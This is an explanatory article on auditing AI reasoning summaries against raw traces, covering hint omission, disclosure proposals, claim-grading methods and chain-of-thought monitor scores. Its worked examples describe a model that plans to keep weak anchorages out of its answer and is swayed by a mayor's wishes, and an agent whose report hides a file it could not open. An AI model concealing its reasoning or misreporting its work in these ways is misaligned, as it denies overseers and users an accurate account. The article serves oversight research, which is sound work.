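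Answers and reasoning summaries also have different purposes. An answer responds to the user, and a good one to a multiple-choice question may need only a letter and a short explanation, while a summary is supposed to report the trace. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary, and that model may have no tendency to leave out hints. The omission rate for summaries could therefore be much lower than 55.4%, or higher if the summariser drops hints as minor details. Young's study shows that a reader can't rely on the answer to fill gaps in the summary.

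### When a study treats summaries as traces

Researchers who can't get raw traces may be tempted to study the summaries instead. Even interested readers can be unsure which they are reading. In *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*, people discussed why Claude's reasoning seemed so readable but disagreed about whether they had seen the raw text or a summary. If a summariser had rewritten awkward notes as clear prose, their impressions would be weak evidence of how the model reasons.

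The same problem affects counts. Suppose a researcher finds that 30% of a model's summaries mention a hint. If the summariser never invents a mention, then:

Share of summaries with the hint = (share of traces with the hint) × (share of those mentions that the summaries keep)

The researcher knows only the left-hand side, and several combinations on the right would produce it.

| Mentions that the summaries keep | Traces that mention the hint |
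|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 75% | 40% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% | 100% |

The model might have concealed the hint in most of its traces or in none of them. A larger sample wouldn't show which, because it would only make the 30% figure more precise.

Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Suppose two companies' models each mention the hint in 60% of their traces, but one company's summariser keeps 90% of the mentions and the other's keeps 50%. The hint would then appear in 54% of the first model's summaries and 30% of the second's, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first model was more open.

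Comparisons over time can also mislead. A study of Claude 4 in 2025 would have included many raw traces, while a study of Claude Fable 5.2 through the API can include only summaries. If hints or expressions of doubt were rarer in the later study, the cause could be a change in the model or a change in what Anthropic displays. Researchers should therefore record which model and display setting produced each text, and describe results based on summaries as results about summaries.

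### Obstacles missing from an agent's own report

An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in several steps, often ends by reporting what it did. That report is also a summary, but its source is the record of the agent's actions, such as the files it opened and the errors it encountered.

Suppose an agent has to review ten bridge inspection reports but can't open the one for Mill Lane. If it writes "I reviewed the reports and found no urgent defects", its summary may include every defect it knows about, but the council would wrongly believe that Mill Lane had passed. The summary omits that the finding covers only the other nine reports. An auditor can often check for such an omission without the reasoning trace, because the agent's log should include the failed attempt to open the file.

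### Proposals for disclosure

Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five kinds of information:

- whether qualified outsiders can read raw traces, along with relevant details of the model's architecture
- how easily a person can follow the traces, on a scale from 0 to 4
- how well the traces reflect the model's computation, measured with several tests
- what share of harmful actions the company's monitoring misses
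- how much better monitoring works with the trace than with the model's actions alone.

They checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October 2026. At least one company had reported each of the five, but none had reported them all. The companies used different methods and mostly private tests, so outsiders could not repeat the results or compare them reliably.

Publishing every trace could help competitors train their own models and reveal dangerous information that the answers leave out. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access only to groups such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the companies. They also doubt that bad publicity is enough to protect monitoring, since OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while acknowledging that its traces had become less useful.

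None of the five items measures whether the displayed summaries match the traces. Outsiders could measure this if they had both the raw traces and the summaries that users saw. In the meantime, a company could test a random sample itself and publish how often the summaries omit something or sound more certain than the traces. It could also publish the summariser's instructions and the rules for deliberate removals. None of this would require releasing traces, but outsiders would still have to trust the company's figures.

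Companies could also publish some traces and summaries side by side. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misaligned agents that did something similar. It printed extracts from the agents' reasoning next to plain-language versions, so readers could check the wording.

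## How to compare a reasoning summary with its trace

An auditor who has both a reasoning trace and the summary shown to users can adapt the methods that lawyers and clinical auditors use on other texts. Traces need some extra steps because the model's conclusion may change many times before it answers, and the trace may include things that the answer leaves out.

In the earlier example, a council officer asks a model whether the Mill Lane footbridge can stay open and mentions the mayor's preference. Suppose the model writes a long trace, then recommends keeping the bridge open with a limit on how many people cross at once. The officer sees the recommendation and a short summary of the reasoning.

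### 1. Fix the reader's purpose

The auditor first decides who will use the summary and for what. An officer deciding whether to accept the model's recommendation needs the facts behind it and any doubts about them. A developer looking for the cause of a wrong answer also needs the attempts the model abandoned. A safety reviewer needs to know whether anything besides the evidence influenced the model and whether it planned to hide something.

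The auditor should write down the audit's purpose before reading either text. An audit with two purposes needs two sets of importance grades but can use the same list of claims for both.

### 2. Split the trace into claims

Next, the auditor splits the trace into separate claims, without looking at the summary, and labels each by its role.

| Label | Example from the invented trace |
|---|---|
| Step used | One bearing has severe corrosion, so the bridge can't carry a full crowd |
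| Attempt abandoned | The council could close half the deck, but the deck is too narrow |
| Doubt | The cables are probably sound |
| Outside cue | The mayor would prefer to avoid a closure |
| Intention | Leave the anchorages out of the answer, because they would cause alarm |

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, provide labels that cover part of this list. They split traces into steps, usually one sentence long, and give each step one of eight labels, such as fact, assumption, plan or reflection. They then link the steps with 14 kinds of connection, which show, for example, that a step follows from an earlier one, that the model has switched to a different plan, or that the model expresses uncertainty about something it wrote.

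Two people independently labelled each of 31 maths, physics and chemistry traces. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for the labels and 0.92 for the connections, far higher than people usually achieve when they judge certainty or severity. However, one of the researchers had already split the traces into steps, so these figures don't show whether two auditors would list the same claims.

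The connections are especially useful in an audit because they show whether a step led to the answer, but they are harder to automate than the labels. Against the human annotations, the best AI models had an F1 score of 0.87 for the labels and 0.65 for the connections. A person should therefore check any connection that decides whether a claim counts as used or abandoned.

ReasoningFlow has no separate label for an outside cue or for an intention to hide something, so an auditor has to add both. Its label for assumptions is worth keeping because a summary can present an assumption as a fact. If the model writes "Suppose the anchorages are sound" and the summary states that they are sound, the trace doesn't support that claim.

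### What makes a trace harder than a transcript

Traces can be very long compared with the questions they answer. In Lee and colleagues' data, the model QwQ-32B wrote an average of 456 steps per competition maths problem.

Much of that length can be repetition. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) used software to compare the meaning of each sentence with that of every earlier one. In three models with long traces, 16% to 31% of sentences nearly repeated an earlier one. Repeated claims should become one entry in the audit, so that a claim doesn't gain weight each time the model repeats it. But software could merge "the cables are sound" with "the cables are probably sound", and the auditor is looking for that kind of difference, so a person should compare the certainty of the versions before merging them.

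Models also backtrack, so a later statement in a trace may contradict an earlier one. Lee and colleagues found that models checked intermediate steps about 19 times per trace and complete answers about six times. The auditor should treat the last statement on each point as the model's position and record withdrawn statements as abandoned attempts. If the summary presents a withdrawn statement as a finding, the auditor should count it as unsupported, even though it appears in the trace.

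Some passages in a trace may be too compressed or garbled to read. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind still calls the traces of its Gemini 4 Argon model legible, although it finds them harder to monitor than those of earlier models. An auditor should publish the share of each trace that nobody could read and exclude those passages from the coverage figure. If the summary gives a fluent account of an unreadable passage, the auditor should mark that account "can't be checked".

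Finally, many steps don't contribute to the final answer. An AI judge looked for logical errors in the traces that Lee and colleagues collected. Of the erroneous steps, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. It matters little to the officer if the summary omits a mistake that the model dropped, but a developer studying how the model fails may want to see it.

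### 3. Grade importance before reading the summary

A claim can be important because it matters to the reader or because it changed the model's answer. The auditor can grade how much it matters to the reader from the text, but needs an experiment to determine whether it changed the answer. The grading can follow a written rubric like the one clinical researchers used to separate critical omissions from supporting and peripheral ones.

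Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) show in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* how to test how a step in a trace affects the model's answer. (This is not the Du whose team studied certainty in clinical summaries.) They stop the trace just before the step, have the model finish it 50 times and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then repeat the test with the step included.

Effect of a step = (share reaching the original answer with the step included) − (share reaching it from just before the step)

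Reading a trace is not enough to tell which steps affected the answer. In one geometry problem, the trace had two steps about a possible error, worded almost identically. The first had no effect, but the second, about a possible error in the position the model had given to one point, raised the chance of reaching its final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

Few steps had a clear effect. With the smallest model's extended reasoning switched off, about 2% of steps changed the chance of the original answer by more than ten percentage points, and the share was even lower with it switched on. Du and colleagues asked AI judges to identify these steps from the text. The best judge scored between a ninth and a sixth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did much better on traces with wrong answers but still did poorly on those with right answers.

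These results come from small Qwen3 models, mostly working on maths problems, so the percentages may not apply to a large model advising a council. They are still a good reason not to write that a summary "left out the decisive step" based on the trace alone.

Testing every step of a 200-step trace would take about 10,000 continuations, compared with about 500 for testing five critical claims. It therefore makes sense to grade every claim by its importance to the reader, and to measure effects only where the audit's conclusion depends on them.

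An auditor can also delete part of the trace and see whether the answer changes. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) did this with traces from a board game and found that the deletions could change the model's move. This test can fail if the trace repeats a claim, because the model may recover the deleted claim from another passage. *Thought Anchors* (2025) notes that earlier studies found that deleting or rewriting many sentences in a trace had little effect on accuracy. The auditor should therefore delete every mention of the claim.

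A claim with no measurable effect can still be critical to the reader. If the model writes that it will leave the anchorages out of its answer, the officer needs to know, whether or not that sentence changed the recommendation. A step can also be logically necessary yet have no measured effect, because the model would have worked out the same thing from any starting point.

### 4. Compare the two texts

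The auditor can now open the summary and make four checks:

1. Look for each listed claim in the summary and mark it present, partial or missing. For a partial match, record what is absent. A claim whose certainty has changed still counts as present.
2. Look for support in the trace for each claim in the summary.
3. For each claim that appears in both texts, compare its certainty and severity, and record the two results in separate columns.
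4. Read a random sample of the trace passages that the summary doesn't cover, to find material claims that the list missed.

Doubts that a summary leaves out deserve attention because doubt in a trace seems to indicate which steps are more likely to be wrong. In Lee and colleagues' maths and science traces, 78.1% of the steps that the model commented on favourably were correct, compared with 66.2% of steps it was unsure about and 45.6% of steps it rejected or doubted more strongly. A summary that states all these steps with equal confidence hides this difference from the reader.

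The fourth check borrows from elusion sampling in document review. It works best when someone other than the person who made the list reads the sample. A ranking tool could find more omissions in the same reading time. Lin and colleagues trained one to pick out sentences that clinicians would usually include in a summary and then show those that an AI summary didn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed 25 hospital admissions. The tool found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of them confirmed as meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method that relied on a language model throughout. But the tool learned from clinicians' summaries, and no similar archive of human-written summaries of reasoning traces appears to exist.

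### 5. Test the checker

If an AI model makes the comparisons, the auditor has to measure how often it catches planted omissions and how often it reports omissions that aren't there, as Fox and colleagues did with clinical notes. For reasoning summaries, the auditor measures false alarms on summaries that include every critical claim, and detection on copies with every mention of one claim removed.

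Some test copies should change the strength of a claim, for example by deleting "probably" or changing "severe corrosion" to "corrosion", because a checker that finds missing claims may miss these changes. The auditor should also check the error rates on a few real summaries that people have compared with their traces, because the thresholds set on artificial clinical notes failed on real ones.

### How much the choice of classifier matters

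Even a simple question about a trace can have several defensible answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 traces from 12 open-weight models to determine whether the traces acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer.

| Classifier | What it looked for | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | The hint as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |
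| Keyword patterns | An explicit reference to the hint | 74.4% |
| Keyword patterns, then three AI judges for traces with no match | A reference that either stage accepted | 82.6% |

The gap was widest for hints that gave someone's opinion, where the combined method counted 97.3% of traces as acknowledging the hint and Sonnet counted 53.9%. In a typical disagreement, the model writes that a professor suggested answer B, analyses the chemistry and also arrives at B. The keyword patterns match the mention of the professor, while Sonnet classifies the answer as based on the model's own analysis.

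The choice of classifier also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was most accurate, and he recommends publishing the range of results instead of one figure.

Mention is the better standard for comparing a summary with its trace, because the auditor wants to know whether the summary conveys what is in the trace. The auditor can test separately whether the hint changed the answer. Keyword patterns may miss a mention that the summariser has reworded, for example from "the professor" to "expert opinion". Running two classifiers on both texts would expose such errors.

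### A worked example

Suppose the trace about the footbridge has 180 steps. The auditor merges repeated claims, lists the 20 that are material to the officer, and looks for each one in the summary.

| Label | Claims | Present | Partial | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps used | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Attempts abandoned | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubts | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Outside cues | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
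| Intentions | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 3 | 6 |

If a partial match counts as half, then:

Coverage = (11 + 3 × 0.5) ÷ 20 = 62.5%

Other weights for partial matches would give between 55% and 70%, so the auditor should publish the three counts as well.

The trace supports 13 of the summary's 14 claims, so support is 93%. The unsupported claim is that the engineer approved the limit on numbers. In the trace, the model proposes the limit itself.

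The auditor had graded five of the 20 claims as critical:

| Critical claim | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| One bearing has severe corrosion | Present |
| The engineer recommends closing the bridge | Present |
| The anchorages may be weak, because nobody has inspected them | Missing |
| The mayor's preference is a reason to avoid closure | Missing |
| The model will leave the anchorages out of its answer | Missing |

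The summary keeps only two of the five, or 40%. It also reports five of the six doubts, at least in part, but states three of them without any hedge. For example, it changes "the cables are probably sound" to "the cables are sound".

The officer would not learn that part of the bridge is unchecked, that the mayor's wishes affected the advice, or that the model chose not to mention the anchorages, even though 93% for support and 62.5% for coverage would look respectable in a table of results. The list of critical claims is the most important result for this reader.

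The summary draws on 60 of the trace's 180 steps. A second auditor reads a random 40 of the other 120 and finds no material claim missing from the list. By the rule of three, up to nine of those 120 steps (7.5%) could still contain one. For a trace this short, reading all 120 would be better.

### Test what readers learn

Scores for coverage and certainty measure what a summary omits or softens, but not whether those changes affect readers' understanding. To find out, the auditor can give the trace to one group of readers and the summary to another, then ask both groups the same questions. A third group should read only the model's answer, to show how much people can work out without either text.

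The auditor should assign readers to groups at random and write the questions from the graded claims before seeing the summary. Some questions should have "no" as the correct answer, because otherwise readers who suspect everything will do well. Suppose each group has 40 readers, and one question is whether anyone has inspected every part that holds up the bridge.

| What the group read | Correct answers |
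|---|---|
| Trace | 34 of 40 (85%) |
| Summary | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Answer only | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The gap between the trace and the summary is 60 percentage points, and the summary adds only five points to what readers learn from the answer alone.

A small gap between the groups' scores would be harder to interpret, because people might understand neither text. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's raw traces as harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries of them. Those ratings measure how easy the texts seemed, so they don't show which readers learned more. The auditor should give people enough time to read the trace and should publish each group's score as well as the gap.

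AI monitors could replace the readers when there are too many traces for people to read. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of whether a monitor can work out something about a model's behaviour, such as whether it used a hint. OpenAI showed the monitor only the reasoning, only the actions and answer, or everything. In almost every setting, the reasoning was much more informative than the actions and answer. An auditor could add a condition in which the same monitor sees only the summary. *Value Leakage* (2026) similarly compared traces with the responses that users see, and the monitor did much worse with the responses for every model.

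OpenAI's score for these tests is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives it in its simplest form:

Score = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it passes)

The score runs from 0 to 1. A monitor scores 0 if it flags everything, because it passes no sound cases, or if it flags nothing, because it finds no real problems.

Detection rates in tests with hints need an adjustment, because nobody can tell whether a particular response would have been the same without the hint. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out the calculation. If a model gives the hinted answer 60% of the time with the hint and 15% of the time without it, the hint accounts for at least 45 of those 60 percentage points, or 75% of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 60% of the hinted answers then gets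 an adjusted detection rate of 60 ÷ 75, or 80%. The adjusted rate is capped at 100%.

The share of other cases passed is calculated from two groups of responses: those to prompts without the hint, and those in which the model was given the hint but didn't follow it. The formula multiplies the shares passed in each group and takes the square root. If a monitor that reads traces has a detection rate of 80% and passes 90% of each group, its score is 0.80 × 0.90, or 0.72. Suppose the same monitor, reading summaries, flags 30% of the hinted answers and passes 95% of each group. Its detection rate is 30 ÷ 75, or 40%, and its score is 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.38, which is 0.34 lower than its score with traces.

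An auditor should publish the components of the score along with the score itself. In one setting in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), the model followed an explicit hint about 99% of the time. That left only 15 responses in which it saw the hint and ignored it, too few to reliably estimate how often the monitor passes such cases.

### What one trace can show

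One trace is enough to show that its summary omitted a specific claim. In the example, the auditor can prove that the summary left out the uninspected anchorages by quoting both texts. If the claim is critical, that finding alone may justify a correction.

The auditor can't tell from one trace how often the summariser omits or softens content, whether it drops doubts more often than facts, or whether another company's summariser does better. To find out, the auditor needs a random sample of traces from the relevant kind of task. The auditor also can't tell why the summariser left something out. It may have had a length limit or an instruction to remove some content, or it may have made a mistake.

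The number of traces matters more than the number of claims. If an auditor checks 20 claims from each of 50 traces against the summaries, the 1,000 results are not independent, because a summary that is too short will omit many claims at once. If 10 of the 50 summaries omit a critical claim, the rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 33%. A second summariser with a rate of 30% in a sample of the same size might be no worse.

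### Who can run the procedure

Outsiders can run the whole procedure on open-weight models, but only parts of it on the leading commercial ones.

| Task | Open-weight model | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| List and grade the claims in a trace | Anyone | Needs raw traces |
| Compare the trace with its summary | Anyone, using their own summariser | Needs raw traces and the displayed summaries |
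| Measure the effect of a step | Anyone with enough computing power | Needs raw traces and a way to restart the model partway through one |
| Test readers of the trace against readers of the summary | Anyone | Needs raw traces |
| Test readers of the summary against readers of the answer | Anyone | Anyone |

An outsider could add a hint to a commercial model's prompt, confirm that it changes the answer, and test whether people can detect the hint's influence from the displayed summary. If they can't, the outsider still won't know whether the model left the hint out of the trace or the summariser removed it.

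Open-weight models are good for practising this comparison. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, published the prompts, outputs and labels from 41,832 runs of 12 such models. Many of the runs include hints that an auditor could look for in summaries. The results would apply only to the summariser the auditor used, and a company's own summariser could do better or worse. Roytburg and colleagues left GPT-5, Claude and Gemini out of their study of traces because those models' APIs returned only summaries.

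Access can also change. *Beyond Training* (2026), which drew on documentation from May of that year, lists a setting that returned Claude's full reasoning. That setting is no longer in Anthropic's guide. Davies and Bearman recommend that evaluators inside the companies, or an independent verification body, repeat their review of what developers disclose. Either could also compare displayed summaries with raw traces.

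Nobody appears to have tested the full procedure on reasoning summaries. The comparison by Panfilov and colleagues comes closest, but it was qualitative. The planted omissions come from work on clinical notes, and the claim labels come from research on traces alone. A first audit should therefore start with a pilot in which two people separately list and grade the claims in the same ten traces. If their lists differ widely, a coverage figure based on either one would be unreliable.
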